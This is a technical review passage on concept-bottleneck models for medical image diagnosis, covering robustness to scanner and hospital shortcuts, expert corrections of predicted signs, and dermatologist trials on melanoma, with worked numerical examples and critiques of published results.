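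None of these experiments with artificial errors used medical images, so the size of the gains may not carry over. Two easier precautions don't depend on those gains. The first is to let experts leave a label blank. *Federated Concept-Based Models* (2026) removed or corrupted the same shares of concept labels and found that wrong labels did more harm than missing ones. A blank is therefore safer than a guess, and probably also safer than entering zero for every sign that nobody assessed.

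The second is to test the definitions before paying for thousands of labels, by having two or three readers describe the same sample of cases twice. If readers contradict themselves, the images may be too poor or the sign too faint. If each reader is consistent but they disagree with one another, they can discuss the disputed cases, rewrite the definition or merge categories. Merged categories can be fairly stable even when exact labels are not. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), the main annotator relabelled 232 outdoor images after three months and changed 54 per cent of the exact labels. Among the images that received a visibility grade both times, 89 per cent stayed in the same broad group, good or poor.

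## Whether expert concepts help in a new hospital

A network that grades arthritis from signs such as bone spurs should keep working at a hospital with different equipment, because those signs do not depend on which scanner took the x-ray. An end-to-end network may have learned to recognise the equipment. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a similar problem in earlier work by Zech and colleagues, who trained a network to detect pneumonia on x-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia was more common in one system than in the other, and the network learned to identify where an x-ray came from instead of detecting signs of the disease.

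The hope that concepts prevent this rests on two assumptions from Wang, Jabbour and colleagues: that the shortcut does not affect the concepts, and that it adds no information about the grade once we know the concepts, or I(Y; S | C) = 0. The second assumption fails if the experts' list omits a sign that tends to occur with a particular scanner. The scanner's trace then helps predict the grade even if we know every listed sign.

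The first assumption is usually safe for the knee itself. But a model works from signs it predicts from an image, and the scanner affects that image. If a network has learned to predict a bone spur whenever it detects the mobile scanner, the bottleneck already contains that shortcut.

### Birds on new backgrounds

Koh and colleagues ran an early test of this in 2020. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background. In the training photographs, each species had its own type of background, so robins might always appear against the sky. They shuffled these pairings for the test photographs, so robins might appear on grassy plains instead.

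The end-to-end model's error was 0.627, compared with 0.482 for the joint bottleneck, although the end-to-end model had been slightly better on the original photographs. The bottleneck therefore did protect against the change in photographs, but it still misidentified almost half the birds, and the share of attributes it got wrong rose from 3 to 7 per cent.

Koh and colleagues explain the advantage by noting that many species share each attribute. Birds with black wings appear against many backgrounds, so the background is a poor predictor of wing colour even though it predicts the species. They warn that the result depends on the concepts and on what changes in the data, and they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

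This protection is weaker in medicine, where a model often chooses between only two diagnoses. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions, with all the malignant ones from one hospital and all the benign ones from another. If a sign occurs in 80 per cent of the malignant lesions and 20 per cent of the benign ones, the hospital alone predicts whether the sign is present with 80 per cent accuracy. Training a network to detect the sign in these images therefore strongly rewards recognising the hospital.

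### Concepts from medical texts

One way around this is to learn the concepts from other images. *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (Yang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) does so with models called Knowledge-enhanced Bottlenecks (KnoBo).

To choose the concepts, a program searches 5.5 million articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for the name of each diagnosis. GPT-4 reads the ten best matches and turns them into yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?" Each question is then used as a new search to generate more questions. GPT-4 rejects questions that repeat earlier ones, that nobody could answer from an image, or that have too few examples. The researchers aimed for 200 questions and kept the 150 that their models could answer most accurately.

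A small separate model learns to answer each question. For chest x-rays, a language model labeled 2,000 radiology reports per question from MIMIC-CXR by whether each report implied that the sign in the question was present. The skin images had no reports, so a version of GPT-4 that accepts images generated descriptions of 56,590 of them.

Finally, a linear model predicts the diagnosis from the 150 answers. A language model states in advance whether each concept should count for a diagnosis (+1) or against it (−1), and training adds a penalty:

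average of |tanh(w) − expected sign|

Here w is the weight of a concept, and tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1. If a concept should count in favor of the diagnosis, a weight of 0.5 contributes 0.54 to the average and a weight of −0.5 contributes 1.46.

Yang and colleagues tested the models on ten deliberately biased image collections, each with two possible diagnoses. In one, all the skin lesions with one diagnosis came from Barcelona and all those with the other came from Vienna. The test images reversed this link. The table gives the percentage of images diagnosed correctly when the link was the same as in training and when it was reversed. Random guessing would score 50%.

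| Images and shortcut | End-to-end, same link | End-to-end, reversed | KnoBo, same link | KnoBo, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, sex | 97.0 | 30.9 | 88.6 | 78.6 |
| X-rays, age | 97.4 | 3.2 | 88.8 | 38.8 |
| X-rays, standing or lying down | 99.7 | 2.7 | 95.7 | 45.3 |
| X-rays, race | 89.4 | 48.2 | 84.0 | 79.0 |
| X-rays, source collection | 99.9 | 0.1 | 91.6 | 52.3 |
| Skin, sex | 92.0 | 69.0 | 84.0 | 79.7 |
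| Skin, age | 95.0 | 61.3 | 88.0 | 67.7 |
| Skin, body site | 94.8 | 38.3 | 80.7 | 58.8 |
| Skin, skin tone | 96.9 | 59.2 | 89.2 | 75.8 |
| Skin, hospital | 99.2 | 10.0 | 88.2 | 77.5 |

KnoBo did better than the end-to-end network in all ten reversed tests. Its average accuracy was 58.8% on x-rays, compared with 17.0% for the end-to-end network, and 71.9% on skin images, compared with 47.6%. (The paper gives KnoBo's skin average as 70.5%, which doesn't match its individual results.) But KnoBo was 4 to 14 points less accurate where the link held. On ten other collections without a planted shortcut, it averaged three points more than the end-to-end network on x-rays and six points less on skin images.

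Two of the x-ray results are still below 50, so those models must have relied partly on the shortcut. When the shortcut is the patient's position, even the first assumption is doubtful, because fluid around the lungs spreads out when a patient lies down and looks different on the x-ray.

The bottleneck does not account for all of KnoBo's improvement. Yang and colleagues also trained an image network on the same concept answers, then let a linear model use any of the network's features. On the reversed x-rays this model scored 55.1, almost as high as KnoBo, so learning about the concepts seems to have mattered more there than being restricted to them. On the skin images it scored only 59.1, mainly because it scored 27.9 on the hospital test.

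A bottleneck was not enough by itself either. LaBo, another bottleneck model, chose its concepts using the biased training images and scored 34.8 on the reversed x-rays. A hybrid that combined KnoBo's concepts with an unrestricted side channel scored 30.6, no better than a linear model with no concepts. The side channel may well explain the hybrid's low result, although the hybrid also used a cruder method to score the concepts.

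The medical texts added little accuracy. When GPT-4 proposed concepts without reading any of them, KnoBo's overall score fell only from 73.7 to 72.9 on x-rays and from 78.2 to 77.7 on skin images. But the texts let a doctor trace each concept to its source. Two medical students rated the concepts as highly relevant, but were less sure they could verify them in an image.

These tests are also harsher than a real change of hospital because they reverse links. A new hospital would rarely do that, and a link that merely disappears does less damage. But the tests are easier in another way, because images from Barcelona and Vienna appeared in both training and testing, whereas a new hospital might use equipment that produced none of the training images. The x-ray concepts did pass one realistic test, in which the models learned them from MIMIC-CXR and applied them to two other collections.

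Results are less impressive on data without a planted shortcut. In *Beyond Explanation*, Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026) built a model with 34 concepts for ovarian ultrasound at the Mayo Clinic. It was 85 per cent accurate on familiar test images, compared with 89 per cent for a group of black-box models. On 644 images that the researchers describe as out-of-distribution, without explaining how they differed, the concept model was 74 per cent accurate and the black-box models 73 per cent. The concept model's accuracy fell by 11 points rather than 16, but its one-point lead on 644 images could easily be chance. The concept models for white blood cells also did much worse when the stains and microscopes changed, even with a pathologist's ratings.

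### When the shortcut resembles an unknown concept

Models that add their own unnamed features need a different defence against shortcuts. In concept credible models, penalising those features' weights worked well when the shortcut duplicated a known concept. Hong and colleagues examined shortcuts that resemble an unknown concept.

Suppose the outcome is Y = 2U, where U is a change in the joint that is missing from the radiologists' list. In the training data, every patient with this change went to the mobile scanner and nobody else did, so U and S are identical. Any weights on U and S that add up to 2 therefore fit the data perfectly. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights, and an L2 penalty adds up their squares. The last column of the table shows the prediction for a patient at a new hospital who has the joint change but went to another scanner (U = 1, S = 0), for whom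 the correct prediction is 2.

| Weight on U | Weight on S | L1 penalty | L2 penalty | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The L1 penalty is the same in every row. Hong and colleagues' proof treats the solutions that put all the weight on one feature as the only optimal ones, but an even split has the same penalty. In practice, the software often keeps one feature and drops the other, and if it keeps the scanner, the prediction for this patient is 0. The EYE penalty can't distinguish the two features either, because it also adds up the absolute weights of all the features the experts did not name.

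The L2 penalty prefers the even split, then shrinks both weights. If U has a variance of 1, training minimises

(2 − w_U − w_S)² + λ(w_U² + w_S²)

which makes each weight 2 / (2 + λ). With λ = 0.5 both weights are 0.8, and with λ = 2 both are 0.5. The model relies less on the scanner, but it loses the joint change at the same rate, and the prediction for the patient falls from 1 to 0.8 and then to 0.5.

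An L2 penalty can increase the weight on a shortcut, although Hong and colleagues state that it never does. Their claim holds in this example, where the correlation between U and S is 1, but it fails if the correlation is 0.9. With enough data, ordinary regression then finds the correct weights, 2 for U and 0 for S, because the few patients in whom U and S differ make it possible to separate their effects. Adding a penalty with λ = 0.5 changes the weights to 0.96 and 0.63, so the predictions now depend on the scanner.

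Their own simulations show the same danger. As the training correlation between U and S rose from about zero to 0.41, the error on test data without that correlation rose from 0.0001 to 1.48 with the L2 penalty and from 0.20 to 5.89 with EYE. At the highest correlation, the error was 0.24 without any penalty and no higher with L1. But L1 failed in another simulation, where one shortcut carried the same information as two unknown concepts combined. It put all the weight on the shortcut because the L1 penalty is smaller for one weight than for two.

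The researchers then tried three real datasets with shortcuts they had planted or strengthened. In the first, the colour of a handwritten digit matched its class during training and the opposite class during testing. Raising the penalty λ from 0.001 to 0.1 improved the AUC by almost 0.9. The second task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and words such as "not" predicted the answer during training. Values of λ above 0.01 reduced the model's reliance on these words but also made its predictions worse.

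The third task was to predict how long patients would stay in intensive care. Hong and colleagues added ten artificial shortcuts calculated from the length of stay itself, and the penalties were not very effective at removing them. This is a severe test, because few real shortcuts reveal the outcome so directly. The researchers also chose the concepts by correlation instead of having a clinician choose them, treating the 12 variables whose correlation with the length of stay was above 0.1 as known and the other seven as unknown.

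One method did succeed throughout the main simulations. It penalises features more heavily the smaller their estimated causal effect on the outcome. But the researchers supplied the estimates, giving the shortcut an effect of 0.001 and every other feature an effect of 1, which effectively identified the shortcut in advance. A hospital that doesn't know its shortcuts can't supply such estimates, though it can ask its experts to name and label more signs. Once U is on the list, the scanner duplicates a known concept, and the EYE penalty can correctly select U instead of the scanner.

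### Correcting concepts on unfamiliar images

Doctors could also correct the concepts that a model gets wrong in a new hospital. A strict bottleneck suits this well because, once a doctor has corrected every concept, the predicted outcome no longer depends on the image, so an unfamiliar scanner can't affect it.

Models that pass on extra information don't have this safeguard. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) studied the consequences in concept embedding models, which keep extra details with each concept. When an image is noisy, these details become unlike anything the model saw in training, and they remain after a doctor corrects the concept. Even with every concept corrected, the model identified far fewer birds in noisy images than in clean ones, a failure the researchers call leakage poisoning.

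In their remedy, MixCEM, each concept has one list of numbers that is the same for all images and a second that depends on the image, r(x). The model adds them like this:

concept's numbers = fixed numbers + (1 − H(p)) × r(x)

H(p) is the model's uncertainty about the concept, in bits, when its predicted probability is p. If p is 0.99, H is 0.08 and the model uses 92 per cent of the image's contribution. If p is 0.7, it uses 12 per cent, and if p is 0.5, it uses none. Training also switches off some of the image-dependent numbers at random and penalises wrong answers made from the fixed numbers alone, so that the model can work without the image-dependent ones.

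The researchers set a sensible minimum standard, that a model should do at least as well after a correction as one that sees only the corrected concepts. On noisy images, MixCEM usually met this standard, and the other models that allowed extra information did not. On mammals, with a tenth of the concepts, its accuracy after corrections was up to about 48 per cent higher than the ordinary embedding model's. On clean images, it was at most about two points less accurate than the best model.

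The improvement was much smaller without corrections. With a quarter of the bird concepts, both models identified about 74 per cent of clean photographs. When noise altered 5 per cent of the pixels, MixCEM identified 30 per cent and the embedding model 24 per cent. A doctor would therefore have to correct many concepts to restore useful accuracy, and would end up doing most of the reading herself.

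MixCEM also depends on the model's uncertainty being high when something is wrong. A mobile scanner's trace that was common in training would not raise that uncertainty, so MixCEM protects better against unfamiliar images than against familiar shortcuts. Its main experiments used images of birds, mammals, faces and everyday objects. For medical images, *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025) notes that corrections in a new setting often require specialist knowledge and do not consistently improve performance.

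### Removing a bad concept and retraining

If a model relies on a concept it shouldn't use, an expert may want to remove the concept permanently, since correcting one patient's signs doesn't change how the model handles the next patient. Enouen and Galhotra (2025) found in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* that deleting the concept is often not enough. Other concepts may carry the same information, and the model may have made too little use of the concepts it should rely on.

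Their method, CBDebug, uses the deleted concept to rebalance the training data. The old model scores every training image for that concept. A second model then learns to tell the real pairs of concept score and outcome from pairs in which a program has shuffled the outcomes. If it gives a pair a probability η of being shuffled, the image receives the weight

u = η / (1 − η)

For example, a dataset might contain 100 knee x-rays, half of them severe, with 45 of the severe ones and 5 of the mild ones taken by the mobile scanner. Shuffling would leave about 25 severe x-rays from the mobile scanner, so η for that combination is 25 / (25 + 45), or 0.36, and each of those x-rays gets a weight of 0.56. The five severe x-rays from other scanners get a weight of 5 each. Both groups now count as 25 x-rays, and the scanner no longer predicts severity. CBDebug also adds pieces of the unwanted concept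 to some images with low weights, for example by mixing a picture of bamboo into a photograph of a waterbird on water.

Six people tried the method on photographs in which waterbirds usually appeared over water and landbirds over land. The table shows each model's percentage of correct answers on its worst combination of bird and background. PIP-Net represents concepts as image patches, while the post-hoc bottleneck uses named concepts.

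| Model | Original | Concepts removed | Removed, ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 71.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 79.4 |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | 25.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 51.9 |

Removal alone made the post-hoc bottleneck worse. Ordinary retraining helped it a little, but the model then relied on new background concepts, such as "bamboo", in place of the ones people had deleted. CBDebug gave the best result for PIP-Net. For the post-hoc bottleneck, the new weights without the added pieces scored 55.6, slightly better than CBDebug, though results for that model varied by about 15 points between sessions.

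The only medical test used skin lesions, with a language model in place of the human expert. The AUC rose from 0.39, which is worse than guessing, to 0.58. The gain is large, but the final model would still be useless in a clinic.

Thapa and colleagues retrain only the last step of their ultrasound model. For each wrong diagnosis, a program looks for the smallest set of concept changes that would correct it, then adds the changed concepts to the training data with the correct diagnosis. Accuracy on the out-of-distribution images rose from 74.0 to 75.3 per cent, or about eight more correct answers out of 644, and the AUC did not change.

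Experts can delete a shortcut only if it is in the list of concepts. A list of only medical signs omits the mobile scanner, so developers who suspect a shortcut should consider adding it as a concept to measure and then remove it. CBDebug also needs some training cases that don't follow the shortcut. If every severe knee case had been x-rayed on the mobile scanner, CBDebug would have no exceptions to give extra weight, and the hospital would have to x-ray some severe cases on another machine.

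## Whether clinicians decide better with concepts

A doctor may trust a model more when it lists the signs behind its diagnosis. She may also be able to correct signs the model got wrong, and her patients may get more accurate diagnoses. Any of these three claims can be true without the others, though papers on concept-based models often treat them as one. A convincing list of signs could raise her trust in a wrong diagnosis, and correcting the model doesn't help her patient if she would have reached the same diagnosis without the model.

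### Dermatologists diagnosing melanoma

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) tested the claims about trust and accuracy on 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists. The network detects named signs, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge of a lesion, and a fixed rule diagnoses melanoma if the network finds at least two melanoma signs. This makes the system a strict bottleneck. Its balanced accuracy was 81 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for an ordinary network.

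Each clinician diagnosed the same 14 images, half of them melanomas, in three rounds at least two weeks apart. They worked alone in the first round and saw the system's diagnosis in the second. In the third, they also saw the signs, named in words and outlined on the image.

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, ran a similar study with only the last two rounds. They tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists, who each assessed 16 images. The table gives the clinicians' balanced accuracy in per cent.

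| | 2024 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66.2 | not tested |
| Diagnosis only | 72.3 | 79.9 |
| Diagnosis and signs | 73.2 | 82.7 |
| Clinicians who did better with the signs | 52 | 34 |
| Clinicians who did worse with the signs | 34 | 20 |

In the 2024 study, the diagnosis alone accounted for almost all of the improvement. The signs added a further 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. In the 2025 study, the signs added 2.8 points, which was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that the result was better because the newer system was more accurate and showed only the sign it had detected most confidently, and because the dermatologists no longer had to rate their trust and confidence for every image.

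Some of the 2.8 points may come from practice, because the dermatologists were always shown the signs last, on images they had already diagnosed with the AI's help. No comparison group diagnosed the images twice without the signs. The researchers reply that doctors remember few of the medical images they have seen, but people can get better at a task without remembering the individual cases.

The 2025 system was also no longer a strict bottleneck, because the researchers gave it separate outputs for the diagnosis and the signs so that they could train it on images without concept labels. The signs on the screen therefore did not determine the diagnosis. If the improvement is real, it is evidence for showing doctors named signs, but not for forcing the prediction to pass through them.

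### Confidence and trust

The evidence that concepts raise confidence is more consistent, although the effect is smaller than the reported percentages suggest. In 2024, Chanda and colleagues reported that adding the signs raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12 per cent and their trust in the system by 18 per cent. But on the ten-point scales the clinicians used, average confidence rose only from about 7.5 to 7.8 and average trust from about 6.7 to 7.0, which are increases of 3 or 4 per cent.

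The larger figures probably come from averaging the percentage changes for individual images, which gives increases more weight than equal decreases. If one score rises from 4 to 8 and another falls from 8 to 4, the changes are +100 and −50 per cent. They average +25 per cent, although the mean score is still 6.

Clinicians also trusted the system more when its reasons for diagnosing melanoma matched their own, though the correlation was weak (0.23). This effect did not appear for ordinary moles. The system's most common explanation for these was "melanoma simulator", meaning a mole that looks like a melanoma, because one dermatologist had chosen that label for most of the moles in the training data. Many participants disagreed with this explanation, and it gave them nothing specific to check.

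According to Chanda and colleagues, participants in an earlier large study of skin images (Tschandl and colleagues, 2020) mostly ignored the explanations.

### Corrections from an answer key

Neither melanoma study let dermatologists change a sign and see a new diagnosis, so neither tested whether they can usefully correct a model. Most of the published gains from corrections, including those on knee x-rays, come from simulations that take the correct values from the dataset. These simulations assume that doctors make no mistakes, never hesitate and have time for every question.

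*Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for choosing which concepts to ask a person about. For one bird, it selected the colour under the tail, which was in shadow, and the shape of the wings, which were closed. Chauhan and colleagues present these as good questions because the model could not work out the answers from the photograph, but a person looking at the same photograph could not see them either. The simulated answers were available only because they came from species-wide labels, so each one also revealed something about the species.

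A radiologist usually has more information, such as earlier scans or the patient's history, than a birdwatcher with one photograph. But if a bone spur is hidden in the x-ray, she won't be able to see it there when asked about it.

Doctors may also disagree about the right correction. In the first round of the 2024 study, clinicians chose the signs that explained their own diagnoses. The overlap between two clinicians' lists for the same image averaged 0.28, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). For comparison, two lists of four signs with one in common would score 0.25. The corrections a model receives could therefore depend heavily on which clinician gives them.

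### A correction that makes the prediction worse

Even an accurate correction can do harm. Suppose a model calculates the log-odds of melanoma from three signs:

log-odds = −3 + 2 × (number of signs present)

A patient has a melanoma with an atypical pigment network and irregular dots, but no blue-white veil. The model detects the pigment network, misses the dots and wrongly detects a veil. It therefore counts two signs, which gives log-odds of 1 and a 73 per cent probability of melanoma.

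A dermatologist notices that there is no veil and removes it from the model's list of signs. She is right, but the model now counts only one sign, so the log-odds fall to −1 and the probability to 27 per cent. The model had also missed the dots, and that mistake had cancelled out the false veil. Adding the dots would bring the probability back to 73 per cent. Mistakenly deleting the real pigment network instead of the veil would also have lowered the probability to 27 per cent.

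Chauhan and colleagues saw accuracy fall after some corrections, even though all their answers came from the dataset. They attributed this partly to rare concepts, of which the model had seen few examples in training.

### Choosing which concept to ask about

A doctor with a few minutes for each patient can't check every sign, so it matters which ones they check first. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways to choose the order in which a person corrects a model's concepts. The simplest is to start with the concepts whose predicted probabilities are closest to 0.5. In bird classification, halving the error took 12 corrections in this order and 43 in random order.

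But an uncertain concept may have little effect on the diagnosis. Chauhan and colleagues therefore give each concept a score:

score = α × uncertainty + β × influence − γ × cost

The researchers tuned the weights α, β and γ on separate cases. Influence measures how much the answer is expected to change the prediction, and cost reflects how hard the question is. For chest x-rays, the researchers consulted specialists and scored the easiest concepts 1, moderately difficult ones 3 and the hardest 10. Someone without medical training can recognise a fracture or a support device, for instance, but other findings need a radiologist.

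The formula for influence can undervalue a useful sign because it averages the possible new predictions before comparing them with the old one. Suppose a model gives a disease a probability of 0.5. Confirming a certain sign would raise this to 0.9, ruling it out would lower it to 0.1, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The new predictions average 0.5, so the sign's influence is zero, even though checking for it would nearly settle the diagnosis.

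One of Shin and colleagues' methods avoids this by measuring the size of each possible change before averaging:

score = p × D(prediction if present, current prediction) + (1 − p) × D(prediction if absent, current prediction)

Here p is the concept's predicted probability and D is KL divergence, which is never negative. The sign in the example scores 0.37. Among methods that don't need the correct answers in advance, this one did best on a collection of skin images, but it beat random questions by less than it did on birds.

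Chauhan and colleagues tested their score on birds, chest x-rays and knee x-rays. It worked better than asking everyone the same questions in a fixed order. They report a gain from five questions of 5–10 per cent in the abstract but 20–25 per cent in the main text. None of these scores includes the chance that the doctor will answer wrongly.

### Doctors who are unsure or wrong

One way to allow for doubt is to let people answer with a probability. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, 89 members of the public each described two bird photographs. They could spread 100 points over several wing colours instead of choosing one.

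The answers people gave were hard for the models to use. People tended to give likely features too high a probability and unlikely ones too low. Even when a program picked the most helpful concepts to ask about, some answers turned a correct identification into a wrong one. Training the models on uncertain labels helped, but too much uncertainty in the labels was harmful.

If doctors give simpler answers, such as that a sign is "probably" present, someone has to decide whether that means a probability of 0.6 or 0.9. In tests on bird data, this choice sometimes changed accuracy greatly.

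Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead train the model to decide when to ask. Each concept has an extra possible output, which means "leave this to the expert". Training aims to choose the option with the lower expected cost:

cost if the model answers = chance that the model is wrong

cost if the expert answers = λ + chance that the expert is wrong

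λ is the penalty for taking up the expert's time. If the model is wrong about a sign in 30 per cent of similar cases, an expert who is wrong in 20 per cent of them is worth asking only if λ is below 0.1, and one who is wrong in 40 per cent is never worth asking. The model can also leave the expert to judge the final outcome.

This is the most sensible of these methods for medicine because it compares the model's reliability with the doctor's, but the results are sobering. In a bird identification task with simulated people who made mistakes about the concepts, letting the model pass concepts to them was no better than letting it pass on only the species. Leaving the final answer to a person was more useful when the concept set was incomplete, as in a collection of everyday photographs where the 16 concepts could not distinguish a deer from a cat. With no penalty for asking a person, the model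 and the people together identified 98 per cent of the objects, and the model still decided about four-fifths of the cases itself. With a high penalty, accuracy fell to 83 per cent.

The method requires the expert's own answers on the training cases, which a hospital would have to collect from its doctors. A model trained on one doctor's mistakes might select the wrong questions for another doctor.

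### Accepting wrong diagnoses

A list of plausible signs could also make doctors less critical. The 2024 study offers some evidence of this: when the system's diagnosis was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 63 per cent of the time if they saw only the diagnosis and 68 per cent if they also saw the signs. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 11, so the study neither establishes that the signs did harm nor rules out serious harm. Not all of this agreement was over-reliance, because clinicians working alone also got about a third of the images wrong.

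Of every 100 images, the system diagnosed about 81 correctly and 19 wrongly. By a rough estimate from the published averages, adding the signs led clinicians to accept about 1.5 more of the 81 correct diagnoses and 0.9 more of the 19 wrong ones. The signs seem to have made clinicians more likely to accept the system's diagnoses in general, without helping them tell correct ones from wrong ones.

Clinicians also rejected many correct diagnoses. They would have scored about 81 per cent by always accepting the system's answer, but scored 73 per cent using their own judgement. Better explanations would need to reduce both kinds of mistake.

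The system warned clinicians when its evidence was weak, but the warnings had no visible effect on trust, which averaged 6.95 out of 10 for confident predictions and 6.96 for uncertain ones. Clinicians who rarely used a dermatoscope, the magnifier for examining skin lesions, did best with the diagnosis alone and lost the most accuracy when the system also showed the signs. This suggests that a list of signs is most useful to people who can check it. The 2025 study found no link between experience and benefit, but it measured experience by years in dermatology rather than by how often clinicians used a dermatoscope.

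Borra and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that doctors may defer too readily to a system that gives no reasons. The eye-tracking data are some evidence that dermatologists kept examining the images. Their eyes paused on more points when they disagreed with the system than when they agreed, both with the signs on screen (23 compared with 17) and without them (20 compared with 14). But more looking does not necessarily mean better judgement, and the signs themselves added more to look at.

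### The trial that is missing

A trial needs to separate the effect of seeing the concepts from the effect of using AI at all. It could have four groups of doctors use the same strict bottleneck model in different ways.

| Group | What the doctor receives | What comparison with the previous group tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No AI | – |
| 2 | The model's diagnosis and its probability | Whether the AI helps |
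| 3 | The same, plus the predicted signs | Whether seeing the concepts helps |
| 4 | The same, plus the ability to correct signs and get a new diagnosis | Whether corrections help |

Groups 2 to 4 use the same model, so differences in model accuracy can't explain differences between their results. If a more accurate end-to-end model is available, a fifth group should use it, because a hospital needs to know whether the concepts are worth the lost accuracy. The trial should assign whole clinics to groups at random, because a doctor who alternated between versions might learn from the signs and apply that knowledge when they weren't shown.

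For melanoma, the main outcomes should be the share of melanomas that doctors remove or refer at the first visit and the number of harmless moles they remove for each melanoma they find. Biopsies would settle the diagnosis of removed lesions, and follow-up would reveal melanomas that doctors had left in place. Accuracy on test images can't replace these outcomes because it doesn't measure what happens to patients. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* compared AI with dermatologists at several German centres but did not examine whether the AI changed how dermatologists managed their patients.

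To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase from 80 to 83 per cent in the share of melanomas caught, the trial would need about 2,600 melanomas in each group, and more if doctors at the same clinic tend to make similar decisions. The Swedish mammography trial shows that medical AI can be tested on this scale.

Over-reliance is even harder to measure, because it appears only when the model is wrong. To detect an increase from 63 to 68 per cent in how often clinicians accept wrong diagnoses, each group would need about 1,400 wrong diagnoses, which means about 7,000 patients if the model is wrong one time in five. Researchers could start with a less expensive study that gives dermatologists stored images, including many of the model's mistakes, and randomises whether the signs appear in the first or second round. They would have to keep the share of mistakes realistic enough that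 the dermatologists did not learn to distrust the model.
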